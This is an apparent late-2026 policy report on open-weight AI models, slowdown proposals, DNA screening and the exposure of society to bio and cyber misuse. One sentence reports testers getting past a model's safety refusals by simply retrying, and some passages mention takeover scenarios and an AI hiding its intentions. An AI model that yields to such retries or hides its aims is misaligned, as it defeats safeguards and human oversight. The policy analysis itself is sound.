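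Research, by contrast, becomes public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the heart of the plan. Each side sees all the other's AI research, and if one government objects to something, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it. In the scenario's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, and researchers everywhere notice. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. Both countries ban it after their presidents bargain and threaten each other.

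Plan A would publish training methods but keep advanced weights closed, which is nearly the reverse of what Moonshot does now: it publishes its weights but keeps much of its training process secret. The authors hope that open research will let more companies in more countries reach the frontier, so that no single company or government controls it. That would provide some of the competition that open models provide today.

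Publishing methods also helps anyone trying to build a model outside the agreement. Plan A says the discovery in its 2031 example would greatly help any secret projects. Its main answer is that a method is of little use without enough chips to train on. The Consortium also tries to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from more training compute, which is easier to monitor.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement doubts that this is enough, because someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then do little good, so the commenter wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research. Another commenter thinks the danger is small because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Kokotajlo wrote that he was open to stricter rules if there were political support,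 but that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Further training is a more ordinary way around a limit on compute. In the earlier debate about *AI 2027*, one commenter gave the example of DeepScaleR, a very small open model that was poor at nearly everything. About $4,500 of further training made it competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics. A narrow skill is very different from general intelligence, but the example shows a reason to limit which weights are available as well as how many chips people have.

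### The ban on open weights and its purpose

The plan bans any *further* advanced open-weight models, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review on LessWrong. The word "advanced" presumably allows developers to keep publishing weaker ones. Models published before the ban would stay in circulation, so much would depend on when it began. If it began in 2029, for example, people would keep every open model published up to then, including ones about three years newer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the estimates given earlier for biology, some of these could already be dangerous.

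Two purposes for the ban are consistent with the rest of the plan. The first is to keep strong models inside data centres that governments can inspect, because monitoring is of little use if people can run equally good models elsewhere. The second is to make misuse harder, because hosted models keep their safeguards.

The second purpose came up in an exchange below the review, where someone from the AI Futures Project told the critic that "Plan A would still work OK without the open-weights ban", and with much more private use of AI. A commenter objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics. The reply was that they probably would eventually, but that this might be acceptable. The scenario describes a large effort to strengthen defences in the early 2030s, which might prevent the worst outcomes. A booming robot economy could then make people safer still, even to the point of no longer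 needing the biosphere.

The agreement between the United States and China could survive without the ban, because training a superintelligence would still take large numbers of chips and governments would still be monitoring those chips. Protection against terrorists would be weaker and would depend on whether the new defences were ready before open models became good enough to help start a pandemic. "Work OK" therefore means that the plan could still prevent an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, even though many people might die in attacks.

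In the 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo thought that open models would not lead to an engineered virus in the years the scenario covered, partly because few groups wanted one. His own project now expects that someone probably would succeed in such an attack if superintelligence were delayed by a decade. Both judgements can be right, because a small yearly chance of an attack adds up over ten years and the open models of the 2030s would be far stronger than those of 2027.

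### Objections to the plan

The review agrees with some of the plan, including its openness about research and a near-term proposal to narrow the gap between the models company staff use and those the public can use. Its objections relevant to open models concern privacy, enforcement and China's willingness to take part.

The plan would let governments read what passes through AI data centres, using taps on the optical cables. If the whole economy runs on AI, as the scenario expects, governments could see almost everything people do with AI. Today someone who objects to such monitoring can run an open model privately, but the ban would gradually remove that choice as the old models fell behind.

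Plan A gives consumers some privacy through zero data retention, which means a provider keeps no record of what users ask. But it limits how much computing power may run this way, measured in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022.

| Privacy rule | Worldwide limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 |
| Zero data retention with some probability | 100 million |
| No such protection | 100 billion |

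If the world used all of this capacity, about 99.9% of it would have no such protection, and roughly a millionth would have full protection. The critic also notes that the plan has an elaborate mechanism to stop countries from leaving the compute agreement but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy, so a government could keep the monitoring and quietly drop the privacy rules.

Some readers thought the critic was asking too much. One commenter argued that few people run open models privately now, that the US government can already, in theory, access conversations on commercial servers, and that strong open models will probably disappear anyway because of cost and regulation. The commenter suggested that companies in different countries might then compete to offer trustworthy privacy. The critic replied that medium-sized firms run open models on their own servers, and that some providers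 use them to sell private AI services to consumers. The critic added that even people who never use these services benefit from having the option, much as widespread encryption protects everyone by making its users less conspicuous.

Both sides expect governments to restrict open weights. The critic thinks it unlikely that people will be able to run competitive open models at home throughout an intelligence explosion, and expects a ban to come far too early. They disagree about whether a plan for the future should support such restrictions or resist them.

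Enforcing the ban would need China's cooperation, because Chinese companies make the strongest open models. The AI Futures Project thinks China would join because the United States would have a large and growing lead by 2029, which would frighten Chinese leaders. The critic is less sure, because China was perhaps eight months behind in mid-2026 and leads in many other industries, so its leaders might not believe they were about to lose. The AI Futures Project conceded that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then want an agreement more.

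Even with China inside the agreement, the scenario doesn't give the governments a procedure for settling disputes. In the 2031 example they bargain and make threats, with the destruction of both countries' AI chips as the last resort. The authors say they considered adding more structure and decided against it. This would be awkward for open weights, because two governments might agree to ban "advanced" open models and then argue for months about whether a particular model counted. Meanwhile, a company would be free to publish the model, and a later decision to ban it would achieve little.

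### Plan S and scenarios outside the AI Futures Project

*AI 2040* also sketches several alternatives to Plan A. The harshest, Plan S, would halt advanced AI development for much longer. A supporter describes it as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Kokotajlo calls Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A, although he wrote about it in much less detail.

Another commenter on the review doubts that anything short of Plan S can prevent a concentration of power, because the governments in charge of any milder plan could agree to keep the parts that give them control and drop the parts that protect everyone else. The AI Futures Project replies that an agreement among several governments, some of them democracies, would still be far better than control by one dictator. It accepts that Plan S is the only option that could plausibly involve less surveillance than Plan A.

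A long halt would limit how good future open models could become, provided it applied to their developers too. But existing open models would stay in use for decades, without superintelligent AI to defend against them. People would have to build those defences themselves, or keep them good enough for as long as the halt lasted.

Unlike Plan A, Anthropic's paper about 2028 focuses on how far ahead the United States will be. Because most leading open models are Chinese, the controls on chips and distillation that Anthropic favours would probably make open models lag further behind too, even without any rule about publishing weights. That would give defenders more time but would not stop the releases.

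CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* gives open models a more positive role than any of these. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it. CFG concludes that open-weight models support innovation and help prevent a concentration of power, but only if societies build strong defences against misuse. The AI Futures Project also sees a need for defences in its reply about Plan A without a ban, so the two groups may disagree more about whether the defences will be ready than about what open models require.

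The scenarios that tell a story or make a forecast compare as follows.

| Scenario | Role of open models | Misuse and attacks | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Brief mentions; they fall far behind | An essay, with no detailed sequence of attacks | Leading labs make most of the progress and no longer publish it |
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) | None | The AI itself attacks humanity | None |
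| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | One open model in early 2026 | No terrorist pandemic; the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 | Kokotajlo, later: few willing groups, a lag too long to matter, and little space |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | The same model, and a remark about activists | No terrorist pandemic | Kokotajlo, later: the same, and superintelligent AIs would catch attackers |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A (2026) | A ban on further advanced open-weight models | The AI Futures Project expects engineered pandemics eventually if there is no ban | In the discussion: preventing terrorism |

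## Whether slowing the frontier prolongs the danger from open models

People who favour a slowdown usually want it to buy time. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t* argues that the extra time could itself be dangerous. A slowdown might make a lab less likely to lose control of its most capable model. But weaker models are enough for some disasters, and people would live with open versions of those models for longer before better AI arrived to protect them. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

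1. Open models will gain dangerous capabilities.
2. Nobody can enforce safeguards on them.
3. Someone will misuse them.
4. The defence that ends the danger comes from more advanced AI.
5. A slowdown delays that defence by more than it delays the open models.

If every step of the argument holds, slowing the frontier lengthens the period of exposure, which is the time between open models gaining a dangerous capability and adequate defences against it being in place. Someone who agrees that open models are dangerous can still favour a slowdown if they dispute where the defences come from or how much a slowdown would delay them.

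### How dangerous open models become, and who would use them

Each new frontier model costs more to train than the last, but matching a fixed level of skill keeps getting cheaper. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task can go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a gaming laptop in a couple of years. She argues that the ability of AI to help a novice attack a power grid will spread no matter how far ahead the frontier is by then.

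But somebody still has to publish the model. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max to itself, and a government could forbid a release. Followers would also have no dangerous model to learn from if a full halt began before the frontier reached that level. For hacking, it is probably too late for such a halt, because Claude Mythos Preview has existed since April 2026. In biology this is less certain, though there is less doubt than the 2025 laboratory trial might suggest. According to a Homeland Security Newswire digest, an analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND suggests that wrong advice from the models held the novices back, as did their own lack of practical skill. Developers are likely to make such wrong advice less common.

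Safeguards on open models offer little protection. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Hardware requirements offer more protection, because most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent a server, and the company that rents it out can check who they are. This protection lasts until smaller models gain the same skills, which Toner estimates might take a couple of years.

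Many people are willing to hack, but very few have tried to start a pandemic. The rarity of biological attackers lowers the stakes but doesn't change which policy is better, because a shorter exposure is still safer. At the rate assumed earlier, one serious biological attempt every five years, there would be 0.2 attempts on average during a 12-month exposure and 0.5 during a 30-month exposure.

### A worked example

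The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Without a slowdown, frontier models reach a dangerous level of capability in month 12 and open models reach it in month 18. This six-month lag is between the four months that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 and the eight months that Fist, Khan and colleagues use for Chinese and open models in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

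There are two possible defences. One is AI that is 18 months of progress beyond the dangerous level, which arrives in month 30 if progress continues at normal speed. The other is public measures, such as vaccines and software patches, which will be ready in month 36 however fast the frontier advances.

Now suppose the frontier moves at half speed from month 0. It reaches the dangerous level in month 24, and the defensive AI arrives in month 60. Open models might stay six months behind and reach the dangerous level in month 30, or they might keep their old speed and reach it in month 18, as before.

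| | Open models arrive | Exposure if only advanced AI can end it | Exposure if only public measures can end it | Exposure if either can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 18 | 12 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Half speed, followers six months behind | Month 30 | 30 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed, followers at full speed | Month 18 | 42 months | 18 months | 18 months |

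A slowdown lengthens exposure by the delay to the defence minus the delay to open models. With followers six months behind, it delays open models by 12 months. It delays the defensive AI by 30 months, so exposure lasts 18 months longer if the defence depends on that AI. Exposure is 12 months shorter if the defence relies on the public measures, which the slowdown doesn't delay.

Whether a slowdown helps therefore depends on what the defence requires and on how much followers rely on the frontier. If the defence requires advanced AI, a slowdown does harm whether or not followers rely on the frontier. If it requires public measures, a slowdown helps when followers rely on the frontier and makes no difference when they don't. If either defence is enough, exposure falls from 12 months to six when followers slow down too, and rises to 18 when they don't.

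The full-speed case is extreme, because followers would overtake the slowed frontier in month 12 and reach the dangerous level six months before it. The 42-month figure also assumes that only the slowed companies could supply the defensive AI. Followers at full speed would reach the level needed for defence in month 36, and if anyone used their models for that purpose, the exposure would last 18 months. Real followers probably fall somewhere in between.

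The starting date also matters. If the slowdown begins in month 12, the frontier has already reached the dangerous level, and followers can learn from the model that reached it. Open models then still arrive in month 18, which leaves no extra time for the public measures, and the defensive AI is delayed from month 30 to month 48. Hacking may already be in this position because of Mythos. In biology, a slowdown could still delay the most dangerous open models, at least if Anthropic was right in June that Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold.

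### Whether the defence has to come from more advanced AI

Kokotajlo's answer to the critic relied on superintelligent AIs to catch terrorists, and more modest versions of the idea are common. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like, from card payments to DNA designs, and contain anything suspicious before a person notices it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's use in biosecurity as to the threat AI poses to it.

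These proposals make a good case for AI in defence, but companies could keep building defensive products from existing models during a slowdown. Radical Numerics, a start-up in the Homeland Security Newswire digest, says its model can already identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. To show that a slowdown prolongs the danger, a critic would have to identify a defence that neither current models nor the slower improvements that follow can provide.

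In biology, Fist and colleagues think progress in AI helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers are short of information and know-how, which a model can supply. Defenders are short of factories, equipment and buildings with clean air, which a better model does much less to supply. An AI advanced enough to run factories and speed up medical trials would change this, and supporters of the exposure argument probably have such an AI in mind. But it would still have to build things in the physical world, and open-weight models would be catching up in the meantime.

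The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the exposure argument. It says in its report on automated AI research that faster progress in fields that favour attackers would leave less time to prepare. Faster progress also brings new dangers along with new defences. In the worked example, the AI that arrives in month 30 may end one danger, but open models match it in month 36 and may create another.

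The institute's version of pacing would move computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research, partly to spreading existing AI more widely and partly to making AI safer or society more resilient. Such a slowdown could speed up the defence. If it brought the public measures forward from month 36 to month 30, and followers stayed six months behind, the exposure would disappear.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

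Many of the largest DNA suppliers already check their orders and customers voluntarily. In the United States, such checks became compulsory for some orders only on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a new policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes the policy in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must now buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested and approved. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory must refuse any job the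 screening software hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, with binding rules within a year. On that schedule, rules covering privately funded customers might arrive in 2028.

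In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays expert reactions that Science magazine collected. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders below the 50-nucleotide threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that older benchtop machines will stay in use and that people can alter DNA without ordering it.

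American rules also don't apply abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and a buyer refused in one country could try another. According to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024 and was considering a law in August 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, who may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

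Even people who work on this full time don't expect to finish soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The screening software will need repairs after that too. In October 2025 researchers showed that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The companies shipped fixes before the study came out, but somebody has to keep looking for such flaws.

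An open model that crosses CB-2 could arrive at about the time the American policy takes full effect, and about three years before the 2030 goals. In the earlier example, a closed model crosses CB-2 in March 2027, and an open equivalent would follow between July and November.

### Noticing an outbreak and surviving it

Screening will miss some attacks and does nothing about natural outbreaks. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which help whatever caused the outbreak.

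The United States already tests wastewater, patients and some arriving travellers for diseases. Fist and colleagues want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend $80 million a year on adding metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The CDC's wastewater programme, a rough guide to how long such a network takes to build, began in September 2020 and had more than 400 sites by February 2022. Adding sequencing to existing sites could be quicker once Congress had funded it.

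Vaccines take longer, mostly because they have to be tested and manufactured. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public in January 2020, but trials and preparations for manufacture took most of the rest of the year. CEPI, an international coalition, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but a fast-spreading virus could do enormous damage in that time, and factories would then have to make billions of doses.

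Much of the remaining time can be saved only by preparing in advance. Fist and colleagues recommend paying manufacturers to keep factories ready and promising to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. American policy has partly moved the other way. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines like Moderna's.

Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter air, are probably the quickest defence to add. Factories already make them, and they work even against a virus that nobody has identified yet. Fist and colleagues want Congress to fund a larger national reserve of respirators, ready for the first day of a pandemic. They also want large trials of equipment that cleans indoor air, including far-ultraviolet lamps. This defence would take longer to add because building owners would have to install the equipment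 after the trials.

Most of these measures can begin with existing technology, and their schedules depend more on budgets, trials and factories than on the next AI model. For biology, the public-measures column of the worked example therefore seems closer to the truth than the advanced-AI column, although advanced AI could still help a little.

### Repairing software

Better AI helps defenders more in software, where it can do much of the repair itself. AISI regards the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking skill as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. In August, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have widely usable models at Mythos's level by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare.

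The repairs they propose would take much longer. One programme, Operation Patchlight, would spend three years using frontier AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, extending work that Anthropic and OpenAI have already started. Another, with a target date of 2030, would translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out some common kinds of flaw. Users would still have to install each repair.

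Mythos and its rivals are already good enough for much of this work, so defenders could still use them during a slowdown. A slowdown would also give repairs a better chance of keeping up with AI's hacking ability, which Fist and colleagues say doubles about every five months. A three-year programme would span about seven doublings at that rate, but only three or four at half speed. That advantage depends on open developers slowing down too. If they kept their old speed, defenders would want newer closed models sooner, and the exposure argument would be hardest to dismiss in hacking.

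Fist and colleagues add that repairs can reduce the need for a slowdown. They write that if software had been highly secure at the start of 2026, the release of Claude Fable might not have led the American government to restrict it.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Proposals to prepare for models that nobody can contain predate the current debate about pacing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observed that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes harder as developers multiply, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It proposed that societies also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

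Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer runs from the first clear forecast of a dangerous capability to the date when anyone can have it.

She contrasts this with trying to indefinitely prevent the capability from spreading. To show why that would fail, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The computing power needed for a given level of AI does shrink in this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that even real nuclear controls,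 which were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases for a limited time, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. In the worked example, the frontier reaches the dangerous level in month 12 and followers reach it six months later. A warning in month 12 leaves six months before followers get there, and a forecast six months earlier leaves 12. If the frontier moves at half speed and followers are still six months behind, a forecast made at the same stage of progress leaves 18 months.

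Her list of ways to use the time resembles the defences above, but adds training for companies that run critical infrastructure and plans for recovering from a large cyberattack. She presents it as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field. One reader of her post warned that "automation isn't automatic", meaning that defenders need to prepare before they can use a model, even if it is better than the attackers' model.

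A longer buffer helps only if governments use it, and the record so far shows how easily they can waste one. In spring 2025 Toner thought the world had already entered a buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens. The lag estimates for biology suggest that between September 2025 and January 2026, open models reached the level that first led Anthropic to take precautions. By then the US government had dropped its earlier DNA-screening framework, and it did not issue the replacement until November 2026. The laboratory trial suggests that this lapse has done little harm so far.

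Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. If AI advanced very fast, several new threats might arrive together, and she is pessimistic about our chances in that case. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer for adaptation. These are reasons to welcome a slower frontier, provided that it slows open developers too. She limits her proposal to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control.

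### Scott Alexander's argument for waiting

Alexander doubts that the public will accept much preparation before something goes wrong. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that people resent even small burdens before a disaster and demand drastic measures after it. He would therefore put political effort into early action only where the first visible harm would come too late for people to respond. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

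He doesn't think misuse of open models justifies seeking a ban now, because he expects small early attacks to lead to one anyway. He thinks an attempt now would use up the safety movement's goodwill and still fail, because Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies oppose a ban. He also partly agrees with those companies, since a private model gives people some independence from whoever runs the closed ones. He doesn't object to otherwise good policies that happen to hurt open weights, as long as their supporters admit that effect.

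Alexander's own main counterargument is that AI might become far more dangerous in biology before any warning comes. With the numbers assumed earlier, that change took two years, and there was about a 67% chance that nobody would attempt an attack in that time. If a slowdown stretched the two years to four, the chance would fall to about 45%. So anyone who plans to wait for a warning has a reason to want slower progress.

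A rare and very large first attack is a harder test for his argument. He imagines an anthrax campaign that kills two people where it would once have killed one. Such small steps are plausible for anthrax or a toxin, but a contagious disease can grow into a pandemic if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and dies out below that threshold. A modest improvement in an attacker's work might cross the threshold with no medium-sized attack beforehand. Failed attempts might also go unnoticed, because doctors would have little to find if the virus never spread.

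Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten first attempts would start a pandemic and officials would notice all the others. Alexander's warning would then come in time nine times out of ten. Those odds are tolerable if the disaster is a few billion dollars of damage from hacking. But if the pandemic would kill ten million people, the expected toll of the first attempt would be a million deaths.

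Governments also have to understand the warning. Someone who runs a private copy of an open model leaves no chat log with a provider. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says, in the same Homeland Security Newswire digest, that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for a biological attack. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters case.

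Those letters support Alexander's claim that a small attack can cause a large reaction. According to the Hindustan Times, they killed five people but put 32,000 on preventive antibiotics and led to more than $200 million in decontamination costs for postal buildings. Even a reaction that large can fail to address the next threat, as the US government left the screening of DNA orders voluntary for another quarter of a century.

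It would also come late. In the worked example without a slowdown, suppose a small attack in month 20 led to an immediate ban on new open models. The model from month 18 would stay in circulation, and the exposure would last until the public measures were ready in month 36. If the government had also waited for the attack before starting those measures, and they took the same three years, they would be ready in month 56, and the exposure would last 38 months instead of 18.

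Alexander's argument for waiting is therefore much stronger when applied to banning open weights than to building defences. By his own rule, it is worth preparing for a pandemic that might come without a smaller attack first. Respirators, disease surveillance and DNA screening take nothing away from people who use open models, so they needn't provoke the fight he wants to avoid.

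## What treaties, bills and industry proposals for a slowdown do with open weights

A slowdown gives nobody extra time to prepare for open-weight models if their developers can keep working at full speed. Yet most slowdown proposals from 2025 and 2026 hardly mention open weights. A useful way to compare them is by whether they cover models already published, further training of those models, new open releases, and people running models on their own hardware.

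As early as March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The later proposals are more specific about who would have to stop doing what.

### The training limits in the MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with commentary on each. The United States and China would run the agreement together, each with a veto, and would press other countries to join. It would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

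The draft's core provisions limit training compute. The table lists each limit and how long that much training would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside the monitoring system.

| Operations in the training run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free | Free | Up to a week |
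| 10²² to 10²³ | With approval and monitoring | With approval and monitoring | One to ten weeks |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | With approval and monitoring | Banned | Ten weeks to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned | More than two years |

The ceiling for new models is lower than the amount of compute companies had already used when the draft came out. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its December 2024 model, V3. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep making it possible to do more with the same compute.

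To get approval for a run above 10²² operations, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to all its training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and consent in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model or halt the run if its abilities worried them. They could also permit exceptions, such as larger runs for medical technology or self-driving cars.

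### What the agreement would allow with a downloaded model

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open. They think governments can prevent large changes to those models, so they set a lower cap on further training than on initial training.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for every token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so under these rules its owner could train it on roughly 16 billion tokens without telling anyone, and on 160 billion with approval. The extra training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro would probably have exceeded the limit.

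An American software company such as Harvey, which adapted K3 for legal work, might stay below the reporting threshold. If it didn't, it would need written consent from a Chinese inspector.

These limits do little to prevent misuse, because small changes to a model can be enough to enable it. Training K3 on 300 million tokens, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment to try to restore dangerous knowledge, would take about 2% of the compute that triggers reporting. The draft also doesn't specify whether the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, one person could train an open model for a week and publish the result for someone else to continue.

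None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles forbids publishing weights, whereas *AI 2040* would ban further advanced open-weight models. Under the draft, a company could get approval for a model below the ceiling and then put it online. More worryingly, it could publish a strong closed model that it had finished before the agreement began. Training limits wouldn't stop Anthropic from releasing the weights of Claude Mythos 5, for example, because a release involves no training. Governments might invoke Article I, which bars activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but that clause is general enough to dispute, and publication can't be undone. The draft's only specific suggestion about open releases, in an appendix on steps to take now, is that the United States work with China on standards for open models that could aid chemical, biological, radiological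 or nuclear attacks.

Whether people could run a model privately would depend on its size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit wouldn't affect someone running Qwen 3.8-27B on a home computer. But the draft counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and K3's compressed weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s hold. Loading the whole model onto AI chips would therefore require a cluster large enough to fall under the monitoring rules. Users could avoid this by keeping part of the model in ordinary computer memory, but it would then run far more slowly. Owners of larger clusters could keep running existing models, but inspectors would be able to check what their chips were doing.

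### Chip registers, inspections and limits on research

Every country in the agreement would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then update the register every 90 days. Officials would approve each transfer of chips and track new chips from the factory onwards. Tracking new chips looks feasible, since one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

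Finding the chips that people already own is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate any data centre with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. This matters for open models because altering a published model may take only a few dozen chips, whereas training a frontier model from scratch requires a site too big to hide.

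Inspectors could monitor declared facilities with cameras and power readings, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it matches. They could also connect the chips with slow cables to hinder training, which requires much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, if both the United States and China agreed. People who reported violations could claim asylum abroad. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and if one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could use sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

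The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. The ban covers teaching and publishing such research, which is nearly the opposite of the openness that *AI 2040* proposes. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. This is plausible for the leading labs, where Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 people are involved. The open developers among them have small teams, with 199 listed authors for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Tracking everyone who experiments with open models would be much harder, since Hugging Face alone had 8 million users in April 2025.

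The design is safe only if it takes effect before dangerous models exist, because it controls training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments must also control its use, which would take more invasive measures. They were writing in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview. A closed model of that kind could still be controlled on its developer's servers. If an open model became that capable before the agreement took effect, inspectors would have to look for copies on private machines.

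### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill along similar lines on 3 September 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). His co-sponsor is Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House from Texas. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development". The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill had evidently not become law by the end of November, when Amodei was still asking Congress to legislate on the pace of AI.

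The sponsors' summary doesn't mention open weights, but its definition of superintelligence affects them. A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. An open model that was legal when released might later meet the definition because someone found a better way to train it. The new agency would have a duty to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It could not do either for a model with thousands of private copies.

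"Match or exceed human cognitive performance" is also a lower standard than most people mean by superintelligence. A court might find that some current models already meet it, depending on which humans and tasks the law used for comparison. The ban on deployment would then also cover companies that run published models.

Whether the pause on "advanced AI development" applies to an American firm that downloads Kimi K3 and fine-tunes it for its own customers depends on what the law measures. The pause could, for example, cover training, modifying or fine-tuning any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

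The firm would first have to find out whether K3 was above the threshold. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would be if Moonshot had trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number. It trained the earlier and smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 is probably above the threshold, but the firm would have to rely on that guess.

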